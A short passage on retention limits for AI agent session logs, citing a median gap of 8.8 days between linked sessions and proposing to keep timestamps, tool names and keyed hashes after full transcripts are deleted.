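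Short retention limits can also destroy evidence before anyone needs it. Khan and K S found a median gap of 8.8 days between linked sessions, so a one-week limit would have deleted the earlier record in at least half of those cases. A company could instead delete full transcripts after 90 days and keep timestamps, tool names and keyed hashes for longer. If the shop discovered its wrong connection limit after four months, the engineer could still find the run that changed it, but not the request behind the change.
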